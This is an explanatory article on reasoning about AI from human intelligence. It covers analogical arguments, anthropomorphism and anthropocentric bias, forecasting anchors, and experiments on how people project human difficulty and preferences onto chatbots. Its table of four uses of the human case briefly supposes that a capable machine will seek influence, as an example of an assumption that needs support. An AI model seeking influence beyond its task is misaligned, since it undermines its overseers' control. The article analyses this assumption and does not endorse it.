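# Using human intelligence as a reference point for imagining and forecasting AI

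## What it means to reason about AI from human intelligence

People usually estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) can do now, or will do in ten years, by starting from human intelligence. They consider how long a job takes a person, what must be possible because the brain does it, whether a machine has reached "human level", or how a clever colleague would behave in the machine's place. A human reference point, or human anchor, is a fact about human intelligence used as the starting point for an estimate about AI. Some of these estimates are sound and some are badly wrong, and the difference often lies in an unstated step in the reasoning.

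Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Suppose one passes a bar exam, and someone concludes that it can do a lawyer's work. This inference relies on the fact that people who pass the bar exam can mostly do the work of a beginning lawyer. It also relies on a bridging assumption, an often unstated claim that lets a fact about humans support a conclusion about a machine. Here, the assumption is that passing the exam shows the same thing about a program as about a person.

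Bar exams work well enough for people, even though examiners see a candidate for only a few days and ask about a small part of legal practice. They work because candidates are so alike in the abilities the exam leaves out. Nearly every law graduate can remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday, notice that a page is missing from a contract, or call a colleague when a case is too hard. Examiners don't need to test people for these abilities, but someone does need to test a program for them.

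Even among people, a result may not reflect ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, mention the student who passes by cheating and the student who knows the material but fails out of nerves. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An exam score is a performance, but the conclusion about legal work concerns competence at a different and much longer task.

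Aristotle analysed arguments of this form. Paul Bartha retells his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The Thebans' war on their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their own neighbours, the Thebans. The argument needs the general premise that fighting neighbours is an evil, which can be treated as a hidden presupposition that needs its own support. For the exam, the hidden premise is that everything that passes can do the work. Generations of lawyers support that premise for people. A reader who applies it to the model implicitly extends it to anything that can produce answers, and the careers of lawyers are no evidence for that wider claim.

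### Four uses of the human case

Writers on AI put the human case to at least four uses, and each one needs its own bridging assumption.

| Use | Human fact (example) | Bridging assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of possibility | The brain, a physical object, can do mathematics | Nothing about the feat requires living tissue | Some machine could do mathematics |
| Unit of measurement | A task takes a skilled person four hours | Tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines | A machine that completes it is more capable than one that manages only one-hour tasks |
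| Threshold | Professionals average 85% on a test | A machine with that score has the ability that the professionals have | A machine at 85% is at "human level" |
| Model of behaviour | Ambitious people look for influence | Something in the machine plays the part of ambition | A capable machine will look for influence |

Using human intelligence to show that AI is possible requires only one working example and a view about physics, but it doesn't tell us when AI will arrive, what it will cost or how to build it. Human performance can also serve as a unit of measurement, even if machines do tasks in a completely different way, as long as the human scale puts tasks in roughly the right order for machines. Using human intelligence as a threshold requires more, because a machine may review contracts better than most lawyers but lose track of a simple story. Whether it has reached "human level"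 then depends on which people and tasks the speaker has in mind. Using humans as a model of AI behaviour requires the most, because the behaviour must have similar causes in both, and those causes differ a good deal even among people.

People can shift between several of these uses of a single result without saying so. A program's score on a law exam starts as a measurement. It becomes a threshold when a reader treats passing as important, and a model of behaviour when the same reader trusts the program with a secret because lawyers keep secrets. Evidence that the score is accurate does not support trusting the program with a secret.

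### Two opposite errors

A bridging assumption can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a machine. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to a machine without sufficient evidence. The standard example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It responded to superficial cues in users' sentences, yet users believed that it understood them and even felt for them, a reaction now known as the ELIZA effect. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) attribute this tendency partly to the fact that a person's own mental life is the most accessible model for interpreting ambiguous behavior. They also discuss Cappelen and Dever's argument that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues do not think this settles whether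 the impression is correct. A more fluent program could just as well produce a stronger ELIZA effect.

Anthropocentric bias is the error of judging a machine by human standards without justifying them, and so missing abilities that differ from human ones. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with two experiments on grammar. The test sentences have clauses inside clauses, so a verb must agree with a noun several words earlier, as in "the keys that the man by the cabinets holds are heavy". Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled the hard cases better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no such preparation. In 2023 Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, to stand in for the training, and the models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than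 any in the human test.

The mistake there was to treat a failure caused by the test conditions as evidence of a missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight. They describe another form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, in which a critic grants that the machine gets the right answers but denies that it is really competent because it doesn't get them the way humans do. For example, a program that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, whether or not any human adds that way, whereas a program that relies on an enormous stored list of sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the list.

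People can also measure non-humans against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that in tests of grammar, a critic might demand near-perfect scores from a network before granting it human-like competence, while excusing people's errors as slips.

Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers fall into anthropocentric bias because they reasonably want to limit anthropomorphism, which would explain why the same debate keeps producing both biases. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that "thinks like a human" and "has no understanding at all" both confuse competence at tasks with agency, the possession of beliefs and desires. Lin finds the dismissive version in the publishing rules of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science,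 which tell authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", as though this were a single ability that a system either has or lacks. Lin would ask which creative or critical tasks they mean, and how reliably a given system does them.

### When a likeness supports a conclusion

To avoid both errors, a forecaster has to know which similarities between people and AI matter. Philosophers of science have studied this as the problem of analogical argument. In the simplest form of the argument, a source S resembles a target T in some known respects and has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something similar. Here, people are the source and AI is the target.

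In 1966, Mary Hesse, building on John Maynard Keynes, listed the features of source and target in two columns and sorted them into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features the two are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack, and the inferred feature Q always comes from this group. In the bar exam example, the correct answers belong to the positive analogy and the model's lack of law school belongs to the negative. The ability to run a case for eight months belongs to the neutral analogy until someone tests whether the model has it.

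Counting shared features does not help much in judging an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to be found in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent line segments, because the likeness, though real, has no bearing on that conclusion.

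Hesse's remedy was to require a causal relation, within the source, between the shared features and Q, and to reject the analogy if a known difference touches something essential. Physicists got a long way by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but on her account the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. Bartha finds the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those twelve and the attraction of electricity to metal points, and he still had good grounds to predict that pointed rods would attract lightning. (He closed with a call for the experiment, which is about as much as most analogies can justify.)

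Bartha's account has two conditions. "Prior association" requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the inferred feature; it may be causal, statistical or even a mathematical proof. "Potential for generalization" requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target and that no critical difference rules it out. By this standard, the exam inference looks doubtful. In people, passing the exam is connected with good legal work largely because years of study produce both. The model came to its answers in a different way, so someone would have to establish the connection separately for models.

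The old comparison of birds with aircraft shows that the reliability of an inference depends on which feature is inferred. Before anyone had built a flying machine, an observer could have drawn at least three conclusions from birds. The first, that a body heavier than air can fly, carries over to machines because a wing moving through air can produce lift whether or not it is alive. The second, that a flying machine must flap, does not carry over. Birds flap because their wings have to supply both lift and thrust, but a machine can get its thrust from a propeller. The third, that flying machines will stay small, also fails. The heaviest flying birds alive today weigh around 20 kilograms, and the usual explanation is that the power needed for flight grows faster with size than the power that muscle can deliver. Aircraft use engines instead of muscle, and a loaded jumbo jet weighs close to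 400 tonnes.

All three conclusions start from the same animals and the same overall resemblance, but only one of them is true. Aircraft have surpassed birds in some ways but not in others, since no airliner can land on a branch or get its energy from the food birds eat.

Alan Turing recognized that a machine might think in a way unlike human thought. His 1950 paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing noticed that the game is unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He considered this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not worry anybody if a machine could play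 the game well anyway. This answer leaves open whether a machine that fails the game might be thinking in some other way.

### Are humans the right class to reason from?

Forecasters have argued over how much weight to give the human case when predicting machines that do not exist yet. The machine-learning researcher Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, recommended reasoning from several "anchors", or classes of things broadly analogous to future AI systems. The obvious anchor is current systems, but Steinhardt thought that new abilities often emerge unplanned as systems grow, and that a forecaster who only extends existing trends will miss them. The human anchor can help predict some of these abilities. A forecaster can list what people do well and current systems do badly, and expect sufficiently advanced systems to do those things, though the list does not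 show when. Steinhardt warned that such reasoning is intuitively very persuasive but has a mixed record at best. His third anchor was the thought experiment of an AI as a perfect optimiser.

A commenter under the post rejected the warning outright. The commenter argued that the premise of artificial general intelligence is a system that thinks, and almost nothing besides humans thinks, so anthropomorphic reasoning is justified here if it ever is. The commenter also claimed that this reasoning had a good record, because people who expected AI to resemble the brain had foreseen the success of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells), the need for long training akin to an education, and rather human limitations. The claim has some support, as neural networks did win out over hand-written rules. But the commenter was advocating for this kind of reasoning, compiled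 the list of successes afterwards, and included no failed predictions.

Steinhardt answered that humans are a reference class with a single data point, while complex systems, a class that includes economies, ecosystems and brains, provide many. Billions of people count as roughly one data point about how minds in general can vary, because they share one evolutionary history and one kind of brain. He also thought that intuitions about people already shape how anyone thinks about an intelligent agent. Forecasters therefore overweight humans by default and have to make an effort to consider anything else. Steinhardt wanted to use other anchors alongside humans. He and the commenter disagree about whether a reference class should get more weight for having many members or for being similar to the thing being forecast.

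One commenter in the thread cited adversarial examples as a sign that neural networks process information in an alien way. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, which a network then confidently mislabels. Someone replied that people do better than chance at classifying adversarial images that look like pure noise, so the difference may be smaller than it appears. On motives, another commenter suggested being suspicious of any argument from human nature that holds for most people but fails for psychopaths, because psychopaths can think perfectly well.

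Millière and Rathkopf consider a version of the same question for existing systems. They accept human abilities as a starting point for investigation, but not as conditions that a machine must meet. The argument for using only the human standard is that humans are the only undisputed case of thinking that runs on language, and that language models learn from human writing. Steinhardt later put numbers on his anchors in *Anchor Weights for ML*, giving far more weight to broad classes than to single examples such as humans. A commenter there found it hard to give humans any general weight at all, because future systems will probably resemble people in some respects but not others.

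## How people project human abilities onto machines

Steinhardt claimed that people give too much weight to the human case, and psychologists had reasons to suspect this long before anyone could test it on a chatbot. More recently, economists have measured it by asking people to predict a language model's behaviour, paying them for accuracy, and comparing their predictions with what the model does. Much of this work concerns human projection, which means predicting a machine's performance from features that predict human performance, such as how hard a task is for people.

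### Why people start from the human case

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. They called this anchoring, and argued that people start from whatever value is at hand and adjust it in the right direction, but not far enough.

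Someone guessing about an AI chooses their own starting point, usually with some reason to think it relevant, whereas the number on the wheel was given to people and had nothing to do with the question. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied self-chosen anchors in the 2000s. For example, an American trying to work out when George Washington became president may start from 1776, realise that independence came first, and move forward a few years. Epley and Gilovich argued that people stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible, so they tend to stop near the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor. The less someone knows, the wider that range is and the further its edge is from the middle. A forecaster who imagines a future machine by starting from a person knows very little about it, so the first machine that seems plausible may still be a lot like a person.

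In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation of why people so often start from human traits when they think about other things. People have direct experience only of being human, and they learn about other people early and in great detail. When they have to guess about an animal, a god or a gadget, this knowledge comes to mind first. They correct it only if they know something specific about the thing and make the effort to use it. People also anthropomorphise more when they badly want to predict or control something, and when they are lonely. The theory gives some reason to expect less anthropomorphism from AI researchers, who know a good deal about the machines.

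Thomas Ward's 1994 study tested something closer to imagining AI that does not exist yet. Ward asked students to imagine and draw animals from a planet very different from Earth. Most of them drew symmetrical creatures with legs and with eyes or other familiar sense organs. When Ward told students that the animal had feathers, they tended to add wings and a beak without being asked. The drawings show that the students started from animals they knew, but not that this led them to wrong answers, since eyes would be useful on any planet with a sun and there is no known alien animal to compare with the drawings. With chatbots, researchers can check people's guesses against the real thing.

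### Predicting a chatbot's marks in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, start with a model of how people judge each other, which they call the ability model. It assumes that a person has a single level of ability in a subject, each task has a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. It also assumes that some results reveal more than others. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 90% and 20%. A wrong answer to an easy question is then ten times more likely to come from the weak pupil, but a wrong answer to a hard question is only twice as likely to. A right answer reveals little about ability if the question was easy and a lot if it was hard. Item response theory, the set of statistical methods behind most modern school tests, makes the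 same assumptions.

None of this is peculiar to humans. Projection comes in when an observer has to decide which tasks are hard for a machine. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formula,

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty,

where λ (lambda) runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. If a question has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the machine, an observer with a λ of 0.5 will put its difficulty for the machine at 50.

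The formula follows from ordinary rational updating. An observer begins by assuming that the machine finds a task about as hard as people do, then receives a noisy hint about how hard the machine really finds it, and takes a weighted average of the two. The noisier the hint, the larger λ should be. This resembles anchoring, except that staying near the anchor need not be a mistake. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows almost nothing about a program may do well to start from what people find hard, and judging the program afresh on every task could take much longer. How accurate the shortcut is depends on how closely the machine's difficulties match human ones.

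To measure projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for the AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They defined a question's human difficulty as the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong, based on an average of about 40 answers per question. Then they gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the people. Its success on a question did not correlate with human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the questions that nearly everyone answered correctly and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

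A new set of subjects then predicted these results. Each subject solved ten questions and estimated the chance that either a randomly chosen person (222 subjects) or ChatGPT (911 subjects) had answered each one correctly. Neither group was told about the other. When the share of people failing a question rose by 10 percentage points, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed, with a slope of almost exactly zero.

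People predicted an average score of 80% for ChatGPT, close to the true 82%, but that average hid a mistake about difficulty. They predicted about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT scored about the same on both.

The slope for ChatGPT seems to be shallower at least partly because people combine a high opinion of its ability with a human idea of what is hard. They may project fully, rather than at half strength, but think of ChatGPT as a very able mathematician, whose results would fall off more slowly as problems get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this explanation by picking out the tenth of subjects who were most optimistic about other people. These subjects' predictions for other people had a slope of −0.35, nearly the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

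The subjects also revised their estimates as the ability model predicts. After making a prediction about a hard question, they saw how ChatGPT had done on a different question and could change their answer. A success on a hard question raised their estimate more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. The effect was weaker for failures, both for ChatGPT and for people. If a program's failures are unrelated to how difficult people find the questions, a mistake in simple arithmetic is no stronger evidence about its overall ability than a mistake in advanced algebra.

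### How far one answer carries

People may reasonably treat ability in school mathematics as one thing, since it is a single subject. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked how far people carry a conclusion from one subject to another. They showed people how an unnamed language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances of answering a second one correctly. They collected 18,972 judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that range from law and literature to puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

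For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates and sampled those more heavily, so the 18,972 judgments overstate how often people generalise. The model could find such pairs because people generalise in consistent ways. For example, someone who sees an AI answer a college physics question correctly may raise their estimate for elementary mathematics but not for Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux take this as support for the ability model, since people would expect ability in physics to go with ability in mathematics more than with ability in literature.

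The way people generalise affects which model serves them better. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If they give it equal amounts of all three kinds of work, a third of its answers will be wrong.

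Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a short exchange left people overconfident about them. These results combine the survey with the models' measured answers. Nobody in the study delegated real work, and real users could notice errors and change their minds.

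### Whether experience corrects the error

Using an AI every day may not correct a manager's projection, even though it shows the manager what the AI gets wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a manager who projects fully and has two kinds of task to assign, one easy for people and one hard. If the AI does better than people on the hard tasks, the manager infers that it has more ability than people and gives it the easy ones too. If it does worse than people on the tasks it has, the manager withdraws it from everything. Using it for only one kind of task is therefore never stable, even where that would be most profitable. Not using it at all is always stable, because the manager then gets no evidence against a low opinion of it.

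They tested the idea in another experiment with the TIMSS questions. People correctly answered 78% of an easy set and 23% of a hard set, while the AI correctly answered 66% of both. Subjects assigned 60 questions one at a time, each to a person or to the AI, and saw whether the one they chose got it right. At the end they assigned ten easy and ten hard questions all at once. The best plan was to give the AI only the hard questions, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving it all 20 would yield 13.2, and giving it none would yield 10.1.

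Half the subjects worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and instructions describing its behaviour in the active voice. The other half worked with a "black box" that had none of these features. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI all the questions, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%.

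These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier run with 309 subjects, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but it did not make the best plan more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of those subjects had misjudged which set was hard for people, and in the second run they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". There is therefore better evidence that a plainer presentation stops people from handing over everything than that it leads them to divide the work correctly. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for this. In this example, over-adoption meant about one fewer correct answer in 20, while refusing the AI altogether would have meant more than four fewer.

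Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a library of answers that people have checked. The answers are generally good, but Dewey sometimes picks the wrong one, and it measures the similarity between questions differently than a person would. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

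The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges whose answers other parents judged equally useless, though one answer in each pair was a more understandable misreading. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones, varying only whether the bad ones were understandable or bizarre. Parents' estimates of the accuracy of Dewey, the chatbot, fell 80% further after the bizarre errors than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen bizarre errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the estimate of later use is rough.

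Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and the two kinds of error were equally unhelpful. A parent would have good reason to doubt the other answers of a human adviser who responded to a question about car seats with a list of baby foods, but Dewey makes that mistake because of a quirk in how it compares texts. Dreyfuss and Raux note that people misjudge each other in a similar way. A native speaker may take a foreigner's basic grammar mistake as a sign of poor education, because it might be one in another native speaker.

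### Predicting what a machine will choose

Unlike mathematics questions, many decisions that people might delegate to an AI have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied decisions that depend on taste, such as how much to gamble, how long to wait for a larger payment, and how much money to share with a stranger. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine such choices for themselves. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

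He and colleagues describe the predictions with a formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's actual choice − average human choice).

The parameter r measures how much of the real gap between the AI and people a person sees. Someone with an r of 1 sees all of it, and someone with an r of 0 thinks the AI chooses as people do on average. A low r indicates what the researchers call anthropomorphic projection. The parameter ρ (rho) measures self-projection, the tendency to expect the AI to choose as one would oneself. A person with correct beliefs would have an r of 1 and a ρ of 0.

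In one problem, subjects could give away any part of 100 tokens. On average they gave 27, and GPT-4o gave 49, a gap of about 22. The estimated r was 0.20, so people predicted only a fifth of the gap, and their average prediction was about 32. With the estimated ρ of 0.35, the formula implies that someone who would personally give nothing expects the AI to give about 22 tokens, and someone who would give 50 expects about 40. The more generous person's prediction is more accurate only because GPT-4o is also generous.

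Across the nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, 57% of people cooperated. They expected the AI to cooperate about half the time, but GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time.

To test whether subjects were simply anchoring on their remembered answers from the first part, He and colleagues included a prediction about a sharing problem with 200 tokens, which subjects had not faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other sharing problems again expected more generosity from the AI, while their gambling choices explained little. Subjects seem to have projected a trait, generosity, onto the AI and worked out its choice from that.

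Later that year the researchers ran nearly the same experiment with 300 new subjects, who predicted the choices of other people. Subjects projected their own choices onto people about as strongly as the earlier subjects had onto the AI, with ρ for the AI averaging 87% of ρ for people. But their average predictions were fairly accurate, and far better than the earlier subjects' poor predictions about GPT-4o. In the 100-token problem, subjects expected other people to give 24 tokens, and those people actually gave 20.

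Experience did not seem to help. Subjects who used AI tools at least two days a week projected about as much as the others and predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately, and paying subscribers did no better. This evidence is limited because subjects reported their own usage and the researchers did not assign it. The estimate for frequent users is also too imprecise to rule out a fall in ρ from about 0.4 to about 0.24. Ordinary users rarely learn how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger, so frequent use may give little practice at this kind of prediction.

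He and colleagues also show how a better AI could leave such a person worse off. In their model, the harm from a decision grows with the square of its distance from what the person wants. Suppose a person's own uninformed guess does 100 units of harm on average, and finding out more isn't worthwhile. An AI that misses by 21 would do 441 units of harm. A person who sees only half of that miss expects about 110 units, and sensibly keeps the decision. If a new version misses by 19, the person expects about 90 units and hands the decision over. The actual harm is 361 units, which is less than the old version would have done but more than the person's own guess would have.

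### Somewhere between a person and a die

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) compared people's expectations of an AI, a person and a die. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810, excluding the fastest and slowest participants. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and said for each sequence whether they would count on the ninth outcome to be a success. The researchers told some participants that the sequences were an AI's predictions of share prices, others that they were a person's predictions, and others that they were throws of a die against a hidden threshold.

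When a sequence had mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of participants who counted on another success rose by 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 points for the AI and 30 points for the die. The AI clearly differed from the die. A simple comparison of the groups found no reliable difference between the AI and the human, but a regression on the individual decisions did. After recent successes, participants expected the die to fail next, but they showed much less of this tendency with the human and the AI. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", though these percentages place it much closer to the human forecaster than to the die.

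They did not assess whether these reactions were correct. The reactions look doubtful, because participants responded least to the die's record, which was probably the most informative. The die's threshold stayed fixed within a sequence, so six successes in eight throws were good evidence that the threshold was easy to beat. The forecasters had only five days of prices from an unnamed company, which give very little basis for skill. Perhaps participants look for ability in a forecaster and see only luck in a die.

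### From online subjects to expert forecasters

Together, these experiments are good evidence that ordinary people judge language models partly by human standards, and that this can mislead them. But they did not test the forecasters Steinhardt was warning. Most subjects were members of the public doing short online tasks, and the models they judged, such as ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. The subjects also made predictions about existing systems, whereas forecasters have to imagine future ones.

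Some results depend more than others on the age of the models. The measured correlation (r) depends on how the AI behaves, and He and colleagues found that in a few cases people's predictions were closer to the choices of other models than to those of people. If a future model chose more as people do, the same predictions would become more accurate even though people had learned nothing new about AI. The self-projection result should hold for longer, because a generous person and a selfish person who expect different things from the same AI can't both be right, whatever it does.

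Expertise could make people more or less likely to project human abilities onto machines. Under Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, people who know more about a machine are better able to correct their first guess about it, and AI researchers know far more than casual chatbot users. Expertise in another field may not be enough. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. But their expertise was in consulting, so the result is little evidence about people who build or study AI.

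Projection might still grow with the distance of the forecast. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formula, people give more weight to human difficulty when their hints about the machine are noisier, and hints about a system ten years away are very noisy. Knowledge of current models may reduce the noise, but nobody can test a model that does not exist. A more direct check would be to ask AI researchers, before a new model's release, to predict its result on each question of a test, and then to compare their errors with how difficult the questions are for people. If their predictions followed human difficulty more closely than the model's results did, the researchers would be projecting too.

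## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

Judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people would do no harm if both struggled with the same tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux found no correlation between the two kinds of difficulty in school mathematics, but other researchers have found moderate correlations, and in some cases strong ones. Many studies measure human difficulty by a count of steps or an expert's rating, which are easier to obtain than the share of people who fail a task, and the choice of measure affects the results.

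### Why people and machines might struggle with the same tasks

Some problems need more steps than others, whoever solves them. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake will finish a ten-step problem correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step problem about 37% of the time. This is true of both a clerk with a pencil and a language model, so both should do worse on long sums than on short ones. A solver that checks its work will lose less accuracy as problems get longer, but it will still lose some.

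Language models also learn from what people write, and people usually write less about rare skills. Far more people have explained how to boil an egg than how to restore a harpsichord. But a lot is written about some difficult skills, such as medicine, because many people try to learn them and need textbooks and practice questions. And hardly anyone writes down skills that everybody has, such as how to tell whether a cup is about to tip over, because every reader already knows.

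People and models may have trouble with the same sentences. A garden-path sentence, such as "the horse raced past the barn fell", leads readers to a likely interpretation that a later word rules out. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models struggle with the same structures as people, and that their accuracy came closest to people's on garden-path sentences. The larger models differed more from people on sentences with clauses nested two deep. Anticipating likely words would make garden-path sentences hard for both people and models, but similar accuracy can't establish that this is the cause in both.

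### Why they might not

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play draughts and take intelligence tests about as well as an adult, while no machine could see and move about like a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had to see, grasp and keep their balance for hundreds of millions of years, and the parts of the brain that control these abilities work so well that people don't notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with conscious effort. On this account, a task feels easy when evolution has already given people most of the abilities it requires, but engineers still have to build those abilities into a machine.

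Moravec's paradox persists. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) notes that perceiving and acting in visually complex surroundings remains fragile in systems that otherwise appear highly capable. But how long people have had a skill does not reliably predict when machines will acquire it. Programs could recognise faces and transcribe speech well in the 2010s, years before any program could write a passable legal memo, although people have been seeing and hearing for far longer than they have been writing. Moravec's list of tasks was also selective. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting the weather on a given day next year is hard for both. Such cases don't seem paradoxical, so people rarely discuss them.

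A language model has a different history from a person's, so different things are easy for it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) begins by comparing two birds. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of text from the internet, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the task, the question and especially the correct answer were common kinds of text, even where this should make no difference.

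"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the models had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

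GPT-4 also did better on common versions of these tasks than on rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear online over 100 times more often than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not going exactly as planned when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer with 7/5 and 31.

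A person would find the two sums about equally hard, so we can't predict from human difficulty that GPT-4 will fail one of them. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected failures, and their results don't show how often the effect matters in ordinary use. They also didn't consider the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. In 2024 the group repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text.

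### Wrong answers to easy questions

The older models could fail on easy questions even where how hard people found a question predicted the models' errors well. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing jobs. For most of these tasks, they looked for a property that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They converted each property to a 0 to 100 scale of how likely people thought an average person was to fail. The anagram "efe" scores about 18, a seven-letter anagram scores 50, and a 16-letter one scores 97.

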